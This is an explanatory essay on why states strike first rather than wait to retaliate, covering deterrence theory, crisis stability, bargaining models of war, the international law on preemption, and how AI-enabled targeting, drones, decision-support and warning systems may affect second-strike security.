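# Why a great power might strike first instead of waiting to retaliate, and what AI-enabled weapons change

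## What separates preemption, prevention and retaliation?

A first strike is the opening attack of a war, or of its nuclear phase, whatever the attacker's motive. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with its surviving forces. A state that expects a devastating second strike has little to gain from going first, and most thinking about nuclear peace since the 1950s starts from that point. Governments have still considered striking first, for reasons that differ mainly in how soon they expect the enemy to attack and whether waiting would leave them in a worse position.

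A state strikes preemptively when it believes its enemy is about to attack. It strikes preventively when no enemy attack is imminent but it would rather fight now than face a rival it expects to be stronger later. It retaliates when the enemy has already attacked. In *Striking First*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Mueller and colleagues (2006) distinguish a preemptor, who would rather strike first than second, from a preventive attacker, who would rather fight sooner than later.

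Suppose two countries, Norland and Estmark, face each other across a strait. Norland learns that Estmark is building missiles that, in three years, could wreck every Norland airfield within an hour. Estmark has not decided to use them. If Norland bombs the missile factory now, the attack is preventive. Three years later, the missiles are at their launch sites, and Norland intercepts an order to fire them at dawn. If Norland bombs the sites at midnight, the attack is preemptive. If it waits, loses half its aircraft at dawn and sends the rest at noon, it is retaliating. If the intercepted order was part of an exercise, the midnight attack still counts as preemption because the category depends on what Norland believed, but Norland has started a war that Estmark never planned.

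Clear preemption is rare. Mueller and colleagues call Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt arguably the only unambiguous preemptive war in a century. They class Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear site in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preventive. Osirak also shows how the categories blur, since the danger was years away but Israel saw that its chance to remove it was closing. Mueller and colleagues assess any such decision by how certain it is that the enemy will attack and how much advantage there is in going first. Political concerns can override both factors, as in October 1973, when Israel decided against preempting Egypt because it judged that the diplomatic damage would outweigh a considerable military advantage.

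### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that attacking would be a bad choice. Deterrence by denial convinces the opponent that the attack would fail. Norland, for example, could disperse its aircraft, harden its hangars and buy air defences. Deterrence by punishment threatens unbearable harm after an attack, even one that might succeed. Punishment is known to be a weaker deterrent against a government that already expects an enemy to overthrow it, because that government has little left to lose. Mueller and colleagues would rely on defences and less exposed bases against such a government.

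The choice of targets matters as much as the threat. Counterforce targeting aims at the enemy's weapons and command posts, while city targeting aims at its population and industry. Both ideas appeared in books published in 1946, which Michael Gerson compares in Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*. Bernard Brodie saw the atomic bomb as a threat to cities and thought that the ability to retaliate in kind would avert war. William Borden expected an aerial duel between bases, won by the side that destroyed the other's nuclear forces by surprise. This would be a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate.

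*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) disputed the assumption, held by many Western commentators at the time, that Brodie's logic worked automatically once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. Deterring an attack, Wohlstetter wrote, "means being able to strike back in spite of it", so the number of weapons a state owns in peacetime is a poor measure of its ability to deter. One journalist had argued that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten old bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were in ten separate, heavily protected shelters, a bomber's chance of surviving so large an attack would be about one in a million.

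Survival was only one of six requirements he set for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters. Failure at any of these prevents retaliation, and moderate weaknesses compound. If a weapon had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the five wartime requirements, it would meet all five only about one time in three. Missile submarines, for instance, did well at surviving but badly at receiving orders, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres.

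Wohlstetter compared two powers with vulnerable forces to gunfighters in a Western, who can each escape unharmed by shooting first and have little hope otherwise. If the forces are protected, the attacker suffers catastrophic damage whatever it does, so striking first does not make it safer. The economist Thomas Schelling used the same image in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) argued that if both gunfighters were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing early or have much reason to fear that the other would. A state whose forces can survive an attack also has time to check whether an alarm is false.

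Schelling used simple arithmetic to show what makes a retaliatory force secure. Two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival. For missiles, suppose that a state needs 100 survivors to punish an attacker, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state owns 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If it owns 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. Each round of one shot per missile halves the survivors, so an attack on N missiles takes roughly N × log₂(N/100) shots. Because this number grows faster than the arsenal, larger arsenals can be safer than small ones when the two sides are equal. Schelling called this result greatly simplified. It assumes that one missile threatens only one target and that the attacker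 cannot see which shots have hit. Missiles with several warheads, which entered service around 1970, break the first assumption.

The same reasoning leads to counterintuitive conclusions about which weapons are aggressive. Schelling regarded a weapon that can hurt people but cannot destroy the other side's missiles as profoundly defensive, because its owner gains nothing by using it first. An accurate missile that would not survive an attack is dangerous because it tempts its owner to fire early and gives the enemy reason to expect this. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, Schelling recalls that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in the 1960s, told the Senate he was pleased to see the Soviet Union protecting its missiles, because Soviet leaders would think of attacking only if they felt vulnerable themselves.

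### Crisis stability and strategic stability

Accounts differ on where the term "stability" came from. In his foreword, Schelling gives the decisive role to Wohlstetter's paper. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces the idea to Schelling's own 1958 paper on the mutual fear of surprise attack, and its method to the models of national income Schelling had built as a young economist. A stable economy returns to balance after a shock, and Schelling treated deterrence as the same kind of system. Wilson says Wohlstetter and others then attached the term to proposals for protecting bombers that they had worked out years before. Gerson credits no single person with the whole invention. If Wilson is right, calling a weapon "stabilising" means applying a model that may leave out other reasons a government goes to war.

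The early writers mostly meant what strategists now call crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Strategic stability is broader. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines it as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. Crisis stability can hold while strategic stability fails. If Norland and Estmark both keep nuclear missiles on undetectable submarines, neither can disarm the other, and crisis stability holds. If Norland then starts losing a conventional war over the strait, and its leaders consider setting off a single nuclear weapon to force a halt, strategic stability has failed even though the submarines are still safe.

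Strategic stability has no generally agreed definition, and it was never the only goal. Gavin (2026) points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that the United States had promised to defend West Berlin against much larger conventional forces, which was hard to reconcile with accepting mutual vulnerability. In July 1961, Schelling himself advised President Kennedy that nuclear weapons, if used there, should serve mainly to frighten Soviet leaders into backing down and only secondarily to destroy targets. Gavin finds little in that advice that was stabilising.

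### The legal test and the choice of words

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another, and Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Customary law governs whether a state may act before it is attacked, and the usual test is named after the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Under that test, quoted in TRT World Research Centre's *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order*, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026) restates this as two conditions: the enemy has prepared its forces for an immediate attack, and it has decided to launch one. The International Court of Justice has never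 ruled on whether such anticipatory self-defence is lawful, the Law Gazette notes, though the court requires all self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. Some states, many of them in the Global South, reject even this narrow right, a lawyer told Middle East Eye. Almost no state or legal expert accepts preventive self-defence.

Governments have a reason to call a first strike "preemptive", because preemption is the only kind the law may permit and a claim of legality reduces the diplomatic damage. The American National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for attacks on threats that were not yet imminent, and the American and British governments described the invasion of Iraq as preemptive too. The foreword to a monograph by Colin Gray criticizes officials for confusing preemption, which is uncontroversial, with prevention, which is not. Chatham House judges Israel's February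 2026 attack on Iran to be preventive and reports that Israel called it "pre-emptive", but NZIIA's *Neither preemptive nor legal* reports that Israel used the word "preventive". Some lawyers also use the terms differently, calling the permitted kind of strike "anticipatory" and reserving "pre-emptive" for strikes that the law forbids.

### What AI-enabled weapons are

AI-enabled weapons are weapons and supporting systems that use machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) to find targets, navigate, coordinate or advise commanders. The four groups are target-finding systems, autonomous or partly autonomous drones and missiles, decision-support systems, and warning systems.

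Target-finding software searches images and signals for things to attack. The American military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, identifies objects and gives each possible target a confidence score, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. This kind of software bears most directly on the second strike. Trinkunas and Lin warn that plentiful sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional missiles could together endanger mobile nuclear launchers, which survive by being hard to find.

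Drones and missiles vary in how much they do alone. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that the International Committee of the Red Cross calls a weapon autonomous only if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Many systems are less autonomous than that. If jamming cuts the radio link, Ukrainian drones can keep following a target that an operator has already chosen, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing the Rules of War* (2026), in the Russian magazine *Expert*. A Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 seems to have done more on its own. Operators directed it to the station, and investigators who examined the wreckage think its software then picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks.

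A decision-support system sorts information and proposes options to human commanders. Maven also counts as one because it suggests weapons and ranks courses of action before a human gives the order. Russia, China and Israel are adopting such systems too, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*. The same article describes how the American military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

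Warning systems detect an attack and estimate where it is heading. According to Financial Express' *Is AI taking over modern warfare?*, India's Akashteer links radars, other sensors and ground-based weapons in one air-defence network. Chinese researchers published a method in 2022 for predicting the path of a hypersonic missile after launch. Trinkunas and Lin think software could help leaders pick real signals out of noise, but warn that it could also invent signals. The stakes are highest for a state that plans to launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands.

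### Supremacy and desperation

A secure second strike removes most of the reason to attack first, but two situations can restore it. In one, a power confident of its supremacy believes it can win with a single attack because the enemy would not retaliate, or would retaliate too weakly to matter. The attack need not be nuclear. Trinkunas and Lin raise the possibility that an attacker could cripple nuclear forces with conventional or cyber weapons and gamble that the victim would hesitate to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

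In the other, a power is cornered and expects to lose by waiting. Wohlstetter called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks" and listed what might tip the comparison toward attack for Soviet leaders: a disastrous defeat in a war on the periphery, revolt spreading through their satellite states and perhaps into Russia, or fear of an American attack. A government in that position could know that retaliation would be terrible and still judge a surprise attack the smaller risk.

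## When does striking first pay?

A government that fears attack has to compare two losses. Let F be its loss if it strikes first, including whatever retaliation follows, and let S be its loss if the rival strikes first. Let p be the chance, in the government's own estimate, that the rival will strike. Striking first costs F for certain. Waiting costs S with probability p and nothing otherwise, an expected loss of pS. Striking is therefore the smaller loss when

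p > F/S

Suppose S is 100 for Norland. If Estmark could still wreck most of Norland's cities after a Norland first strike, F might be 80, and Norland should strike first only if it puts the chance of an Estmark attack above 0.8. If a first strike would destroy most of Estmark's missiles, F might be 30, and a chance just above 0.3 would be enough for Norland to attack, even though it would then believe peace was more than twice as likely as war.

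Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, notes that even a state that doesn't want war may see a first strike as the least bad option once war looks likely enough. Wohlstetter thought cornered Soviet leaders might see it that way. In these terms, a secure second-strike capability raises F toward S.

The formula gives Norland the same loss from striking whether or not Estmark was about to attack. Schelling used a more general rule, under which striking first is better when the odds of an enemy attack, p/(1 − p), exceed the loss from attacking needlessly divided by the extra loss from waiting when the enemy is about to attack. With F = 30 and S = 100, these losses are 30 and 70, so the odds must exceed 30 to 70, which is again a probability of 0.3.

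### How one side's threshold frightens the other

Norland's threshold also matters to Estmark. Suppose Estmark's analysts cannot see how frightened Norland is. They think there is a 5 per cent chance that Norland's estimate of the probability of an Estmark attack has passed 0.8, and a 40 per cent chance that it has passed 0.3. When new missiles cut Norland's threshold from 0.8 to 0.3, Estmark's estimate of the probability that Norland will attack rises from 0.05 to 0.4, although nobody in Norland has become more hostile. Estmark still waits if its own threshold is 0.8, but it now has reason to strike if its threshold is also 0.3. Norland can work this out, so it becomes more afraid too.

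Schelling illustrated the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could drive each other to war this way, with each round of "he thinks that I think" adding to the danger.

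His answer, which he also set out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was mostly no. In his game, peace is worth 1 to each side, striking a rival who waits is worth 0.5, a simultaneous attack is worth 0, and waiting while the rival strikes is worth −0.5. Both sides therefore prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack. Schelling then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, error or a hidden preference for war, and assumed that both sides know both chances. The table shows each side's expected payoff from waiting or striking if the other side chooses to wait.

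| Chance of an irrational attack | Norland: wait / strike | Estmark: wait / strike | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland 0.2, Estmark 0.2 | 0.64 / 0.40 | 0.64 / 0.40 | Both choose to wait |
| Norland 0.2, Estmark 0.8 | −0.14 / 0.10 | 0.46 / 0.40 | Both strike |
| Norland 0.8, Estmark 0.8 | 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.04 / 0.10 | Both strike |

When only Estmark is unreliable, Estmark would rather wait. But it knows that Norland will strike because waiting is too dangerous, so it strikes as well. With these payoffs, war is certain if either side's chance of attacking irrationally is above 0.5. If both are below 0.5, the danger equals the original chances of an irrational attack. Schelling found no middle range in which fears multiply, even when the players moved in turn and could anticipate each other's later moves. The spiral between Norland and Estmark above depended on neither government being able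 to see what the other feared, which this game rules out.

Fears do compound when fear makes an attack more likely through something other than a clear-headed decision, such as nervousness. A frightened man is more likely to shoot. His opponent can see that he is frightened and becomes afraid too, which frightens the first man further. A council that votes on whether to attack can behave in much the same way even if every member is rational. Members have different thresholds for attacking, so more of them vote to attack as the danger rises, and chance absences can decide the result.

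Warning systems can also lead each side to make the other more likely to attack. A system can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid will tell its officers to act on weaker evidence. That makes a mistaken attack more likely, which gives the rival reason to do the same. This process may stabilize or keep escalating. Even if it stabilizes, both sides are worse off than if they had agreed to react more slowly. Such an agreement is hard to enforce because neither side can inspect the instructions the other has given its officers.

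Some of the remedies Schelling draws from this look perverse. A rich state may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, since fewer false alarms make both sides safer. A state may also gain by giving up its own ability to achieve surprise. If Estmark has a 0.6 chance of attacking irrationally and Norland a 0.2 chance, Norland does better to strike, so both strike and both get a payoff of 0. If Norland visibly could not achieve surprise, it would wait, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.08.

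Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains how thresholds can fall in peacetime without anyone wanting war. The security dilemma is that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but that navy could also seize German colonies and trade. The dilemma is worst for states that an enemy could destroy quickly. Jervis compares them to a starving hunter who would die if his companions let him down even once. He will chase a rabbit instead of helping them catch a stag, even if he prefers venison and largely trusts them.

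Governments can also try to lower the rival's p. When Khrushchev indicated during the Cuban missile crisis that he would withdraw his missiles, he also told Kennedy that Soviet leaders knew they could not attack the United States successfully. Jervis reads this as an assurance that the United States had no reason to strike preemptively.

### An index of first-strike stability

In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, RAND analysts Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) later tried to measure this pressure for the American and Soviet arsenals. Their term, first-strike stability, means much the same as crisis stability. They consider it a more demanding test than deterrence. An arsenal may deter a surprise attack in peacetime and still fail this test, because in a crisis a side that waits risks being struck first.

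Kent and Thaler's index divides each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, then multiplies the two ratios. Each ratio is that side's F/S threshold. An index of 1 means that neither side would fare better by going first, and an index near zero means that at least one side would fare much better by doing so. If Norland and Estmark both have thresholds of 0.8, the index is 0.64. If only Norland's falls to 0.3, the index drops to 0.24, and if both fall to 0.3, it drops to 0.09.

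In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) judged stability between the superpowers to be robust at the time, but found that a nationwide missile defence on either side would generally erode it. For example, suppose Norland can shoot down 100 warheads. If Estmark strikes first with 2,000 warheads, 1,900 still arrive, so S hardly changes. If Norland strikes first and only 150 Estmark warheads survive to retaliate, just 50 arrive, so F falls steeply. The defence therefore helps Norland much more if it strikes first, which increases its incentive to do so.

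The index leaves out p, so it ignores political relations between the two countries. Two close allies with exposed missiles would score badly even though neither was in danger. Multiplying the ratios also hides which side is under pressure, since thresholds of 0.8 and 0.3 give almost the same score as two thresholds of 0.49. The index is most useful for comparing two arsenals, or one arsenal before and after a new weapon, when the dispute between the countries stays the same.

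### The price of a disarming strike

So far F has been a single known number, but a disarming strike is a gamble with two very different results. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence, gives the break-even point for this gamble between nuclear powers. Let q be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, V the gain if it does, D the damage if it fails, and I the cost of carrying it out. The strike is worth qV − (1 − q)D − I on average. If waiting is worth zero, the strike pays only when V is greater than

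V* = (I + (1 − q)D)/q

With D = 1,000 and I = 10, the results are:

| Chance of success, q | Break-even gain, V* |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,020 |
| 0.90 | 122 |
| 0.99 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 11 |

Raising q from 90 to 99 per cent makes failure ten times rarer and cuts the required gain by a factor of six. Beyond 99.9 per cent, further improvement reduces the required gain very little, because the gain must still make up for what the attacker expends on the operation itself. Whether AI could push q that high is a separate, technical question.

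Leaders would have to estimate q for an operation that nobody has carried out, and a small error can turn an expected gain into an expected loss. Suppose victory is worth 50 and planners estimate q at 0.99. They would expect the strike to gain about 30, but if q is really 0.90, the strike has an expected loss of 65.

In a crisis, the enemy may attack while a state waits, a risk that Tan's formula leaves out. Waiting then carries an expected loss of pS, where p is the chance Norland gives to an attack by Estmark and S is the loss from waiting if the attack comes. This lowers the break-even gain, V*, to (I + (1 − q)D − pS)/q. Suppose S is 1,000, the same as the damage from a failed strike, and q stays at 0.90. If Norland thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Estmark will attack, V* drops from 122 to 11, as much as it would if the strike's reliability rose from 90 to 99.9 per cent in peacetime.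 If Norland thinks the chance is one in five, V* is below zero, and Norland would strike even with nothing to gain except its safety. Confidence in the weapons and fear of the enemy can therefore substitute for each other, and a state with a fair amount of both would strike for very little gain.

### Why the two sides fail to make a deal

An expected gain from war does not fully explain why governments fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end could divide the disputed goods accordingly and avoid these losses. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives several reasons why rational governments might fail to do this, including a large advantage in striking first.

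Treat the strait as worth 1 in total, and let x be Norland's share. Norland wins a war with probability p_f if it attacks first and p_s if Estmark does, and the war costs them c_N and c_E. Norland will leave the peace alone only if x is at least p_f − c_N. Estmark will do so only if x is at most p_s + c_E. No share satisfies both when

p_f − p_s > c_N + c_E

Suppose war costs each side 0.15. If each side has an even chance of winning no matter who attacks, neither gains by attacking as long as Norland's share is between 0.35 and 0.65. If the attacker's chance of winning is 0.6, that range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. If the attacker's chance is 0.7, no share prevents an attack, because Norland will attack if it has less than 0.55 and Estmark will attack if Norland has more than 0.45.

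At that point, there are still deals that both sides prefer to war. An even split gives each side 0.5, while a war in which both attack at once gives each only 0.35. But no deal enforces itself any longer, because a side that keeps its word gives the other the chance to attack first, and no higher authority can punish a breach. Repeated dealings, which often build trust between people, help little here because a state that loses everything in the first round cannot retaliate in a later one.

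Fearon argues that a first-strike advantage can eliminate the bargaining range only if it improves the attacker's chance of winning. If going first only reduces the attacker's losses, the range narrows but does not vanish. If new weapons merely make wars more decisive, with total victory and total defeat both more likely, cautious states may become less willing to fight.

Fearon also doubts that a first-strike advantage large enough to rule out any peaceful deal has ever caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 apparently believed that striking first brought very large advantages, but he finds none of them arguing that this made peace impossible. They had already lived in peace with the same military technology. Going first became a military concern only late in the July crisis, and even then it had political disadvantages. Fearon thinks it more plausible that the advantage narrowed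 the range of workable deals, so that relatively few shows of resolve were enough to commit both sides to war.

### A fast shift in power

The same inability to make binding promises can cause preventive war. A declining state might accept a generous settlement if it could trust the rising state to honour it later. The rising state cannot make that promise believable, because it will have both the strength and the incentive to demand more. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and may not expect an attack at all. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia's growing army. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans, where its gains threatened the stability of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary.

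Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for such wars. Fighting breaks out when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning what there is to divide minus what each side could secure for itself by fighting. In his simplest case, war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

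Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the critical shift in the chance of winning is 0.25. Norland would make a deal if it expected Estmark's chance of winning to rise from 0.4 to 0.6, but would attack if it expected a rise to 0.7. Speed matters because a slow shift gives the two sides time to adjust the terms step by step. Fearon adds that a rising state can sometimes avoid the attack by giving up part of its new strength, as European powers once did by letting their rivals take territory in compensation.

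Powell then shows that preemption has the same structure as preventive war. In both, a state attacks because its advantage is about to pass to the other side. A state that negotiates when it could have attacked gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. Suppose striking first raises a state's chance of winning by f, and being struck first lowers it by f. Bargaining then fails when 2f(1 − d) > d, which is the inequality for preventive war with 2f in place of Δ.

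Under the formula, if war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to make war rational, because a state's chance of winning cannot rise by more than 1. A nuclear war between two states with secure second strikes would destroy far more than half. A strike that disarmed the enemy could reduce the destruction, and the reasoning that once led to preventive wars between conventional powers would then apply again.

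Powell identifies another reason for war, which doesn't require a shift in power. Deterring an enemy costs money every year for as long as the threat lasts. A government may decide that the total would exceed the expected cost of one war that removed the threat for good.

### The option of backing down

Besides striking or waiting, a government can concede. The F/S calculation leaves out this option, but Powell's work on crisis stability includes it. Suppose conceding the strait would mean a loss of 20 for Norland and would end the danger. With F = 30 and S = 100, Norland would rather concede than wait once p passes 0.2, so it would concede before p reached 0.3, the point at which it would otherwise strike. The first-strike advantage is as large as before, but Norland has no reason to use it. Powell studies games that remain completely stable despite such advantages, and concludes that strategists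 have focused too narrowly on them.

Backing down removes a state's incentive to strike only if the state would lose less by backing down than by starting a war, and only if backing down stops the attack. If Norland thinks that a one-in-ten chance of attack would remain after it conceded, its expected loss from conceding rises from 20 to 30, and striking is just as good. If Estmark demands that the Norland government dissolve itself, that government might lose 90 by conceding, so conceding would not remove its incentive to strike.

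To avoid a strike, governments must also be able to back down. Jervis notes that when both sides would find a breakdown worse than giving in, each tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, for example by making a public commitment that it cannot easily abandon. Such a commitment makes it harder for the government to back down. If both sides succeed in committing themselves, each loses the option that would have kept it from striking.

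*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) examines the stage before a conventional war begins. In its model, an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons dramatically lowers the probability of conventional war, because governments have more reason to avoid a small war that they know could quickly become a nuclear one. Nuclear stability may therefore make conventional war more likely, but first-strike incentives can still raise the overall risk of nuclear war. For example, if they cut the chance of a conventional war from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but raised the chance that such a war turns nuclear from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, the overall chance of a nuclear war would double from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

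### What the models leave out

The calculations take p as given, and governments often estimate it badly. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that no country had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. Jervis uses the exchange to show how a state can misread its rival. If Norland assumes that everyone knows its weapons are defensive, it will take any Estmark objection as evidence of hostile plans, so Estmark's fear will raise Norland's estimate of p. Some officials overlook the peaceful option. A British army memorandum of 1903 on railway building near the Persian-Afghan border compared the results if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, but left out the case in which neither did.

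British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Better information lowers the risk of war between two states that are only afraid of each other, but it can raise the risk when one wants something the other will never concede.

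States cannot safely share some information. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were nearly certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more than Russia about both armies. Fearon argues that Japan might have won concessions by convincing Russia of its strength, but explaining how it planned to win could have spoiled the plan. An advantage that depends on surprise is therefore especially hard to use in bargaining.

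The models also treat a state as a single person, although the people who choose war may not be the ones who suffer from it. Fearon sets aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of war while the population bears the losses, but he thinks these cases are very important in practice. Powell describes wars that a united government would not fight, which arise because factions inside a country cannot trust each other to share power and wealth. Backing down may also be far worse for a leader who would lose office over it than for the country.

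Leaders may not weigh costs this way at all. *Studying first-strike stability with knowledge-based models of human decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) suggests that leaders could strike first more out of desperation and fatalism than calculation. A fatalistic leader in effect sets p at 1, so any F smaller than S justifies a strike, and even a very secure retaliatory force on the other side gives only a thin margin of safety.

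It is hard to tell from past crises which model is right. Studies disagree on whether nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on how crises end. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes this disagreement partly to differences between crises in how strong the incentives for first use are and how far leaders can control escalation. The F/S threshold describes a choice, so it fits best where leaders keep control. If they lose control, a war can begin while both governments still prefer to wait.

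## When would a power sure of its supremacy strike first?

A government that is sure of winning a war still needs a reason to fight it now. The usual reason is a window of opportunity, a period in which it holds an advantage it expects to lose. Van Evera's *Causes of War* gives Germany in 1939 as an example. Germany had recently outspent Britain and France combined on arms by about two to one, but they had 50 percent more manufacturing and were catching up. That August, Hitler told his generals that conditions for war were better than they would be in two or three years. A state can also face a window of vulnerability, which is a growing exposure to attack. The same shift in power can open both windows if a state expects to fall from dominance to helplessness.

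A window explains when a government attacks, and three expectations make the likely losses look acceptable. The government expects a short war and little retaliation. It also expects its opening attack to destroy weapons that would otherwise hit its own territory, which strategists call damage limitation.

Expectations of light retaliation and a short war tend to fail together because both depend on the success of the first strike. Suppose Estmark has 200 missiles and Norland expects to destroy 190 of them in the first hour. Norland plans for ten missiles in reply and a war of a few days. If it destroys only 150, Estmark can retaliate with 50 missiles, five times as many as Norland planned for, and the war lasts longer.

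Van Evera lists four conditions for a real advantage in striking first. The attacker must achieve surprise, the surprise must change the balance of forces, the change must affect who can conquer whom, and the political penalty for attacking must not outweigh the military gain. Suppose Norland starts with half of Estmark's forces, and a surprise attack leaves it with twice as many. If an invader needs less than a two-to-one advantage, Norland can now conquer Estmark. If an invader needs three to one, neither side can conquer the other before or after the attack. Van Evera thinks the political penalty usually cancels the military gain, because a first strike pushes neutral states towards the victim and makes the victim's population more willing to fight.

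### False optimism

Van Evera surveyed thirty wars and concluded that at least some false optimism about relative strength preceded every major war since 1740. In 1937 the Japanese army boasted that it could defeat China in three months with five divisions, but China was still fighting when Japan surrendered in 1945. Leaders also misjudge the enemy's will and how allies will behave. The Argentine junta that seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 thought a British campaign to retake them was inconceivable and expected the United States to stay neutral. Even winners often underestimate how long and deadly a war will be. Mao predicted in October 1950 that China's war with the United States in Korea would probably be small and short, but about 900,000 Chinese died in it.

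Van Evera partly admits a weakness in this evidence. He studied wars and did not systematically measure optimism in peacetime, so he cannot say how often confident governments stayed at peace. Boasts are also easy to find after a war, and some officers may have made them to encourage their troops. He replies that governments at peace more often underestimate their own strength, as the United States did in the 1950s when it feared it had fallen behind the Soviet Union in bombers and then in missiles. His reply rests on a general reading of history, not a count, but it makes it less likely that false optimism is just as common in peacetime as before wars.

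Van Evera also argues that a belief in first-move advantages contributed to seven major wars after 1740. Among them he found only one weak instance of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that worried Schelling, which fits Schelling's own finding that such fears rarely multiply between rational opponents. Secrecy did more harm than this fear because a government that depends on surprise cannot safely show its strength to win concessions, as Fearon noted of Japan in 1904.

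Van Evera's clearest example is China's intervention in Korea. Chinese commanders needed surprise to defeat the American-led force advancing through North Korea, so they hid their troops and pretended to be weak. In mid-November 1950 the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, thought he faced at most 70,000 Chinese soldiers, when there were at least 260,000. Van Evera suggests that the United States might have stopped short of the Chinese border if MacArthur had known this. The deception gave the stronger power false confidence, which helped to bring on its war with China.

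Van Evera thinks that large first-move advantages and real windows are rare and that governments often imagine them. Israel in 1967 and Japan in 1904 gained from preventive attacks, but he judges that many, perhaps most, governments that launched such wars suffered disaster.

### Preventive war against the Soviet Union

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it kept a large lead for years after that. Some US officials wanted to attack while the lead lasted. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) traces the idea to air-power theory. If no defence could stop every bomber, the safest course was to destroy the enemy's bombers on the ground. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy committed an act of war by building a force meant for America's eventual destruction, which would make attacking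 that force self-defence.

The idea of striking first reached the president. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini called for a new definition of aggression that would let the United States attack before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs and noted that the choice was political.

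Preventive war never became US policy. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". When Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, the air force chief of staff removed him from his post. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against treating the memoirs as a full account of the time, because the war plans of those years aimed more at winning a war than at deterring one.

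Gentile explains America's restraint partly by a widespread belief that the country should not strike first, and partly by the difficulty of saying what would justify an attack. Hostile speeches about the end of capitalism seemed insufficient, and it was debatable whether a Soviet bomb would be enough. The military prospects were also poor. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities, predicted that they would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without breaking the population's will, and might unite the people. The Soviet Union could do little to American cities in those years, but it could retaliate against America's allies by overrunning much of Western Europe.

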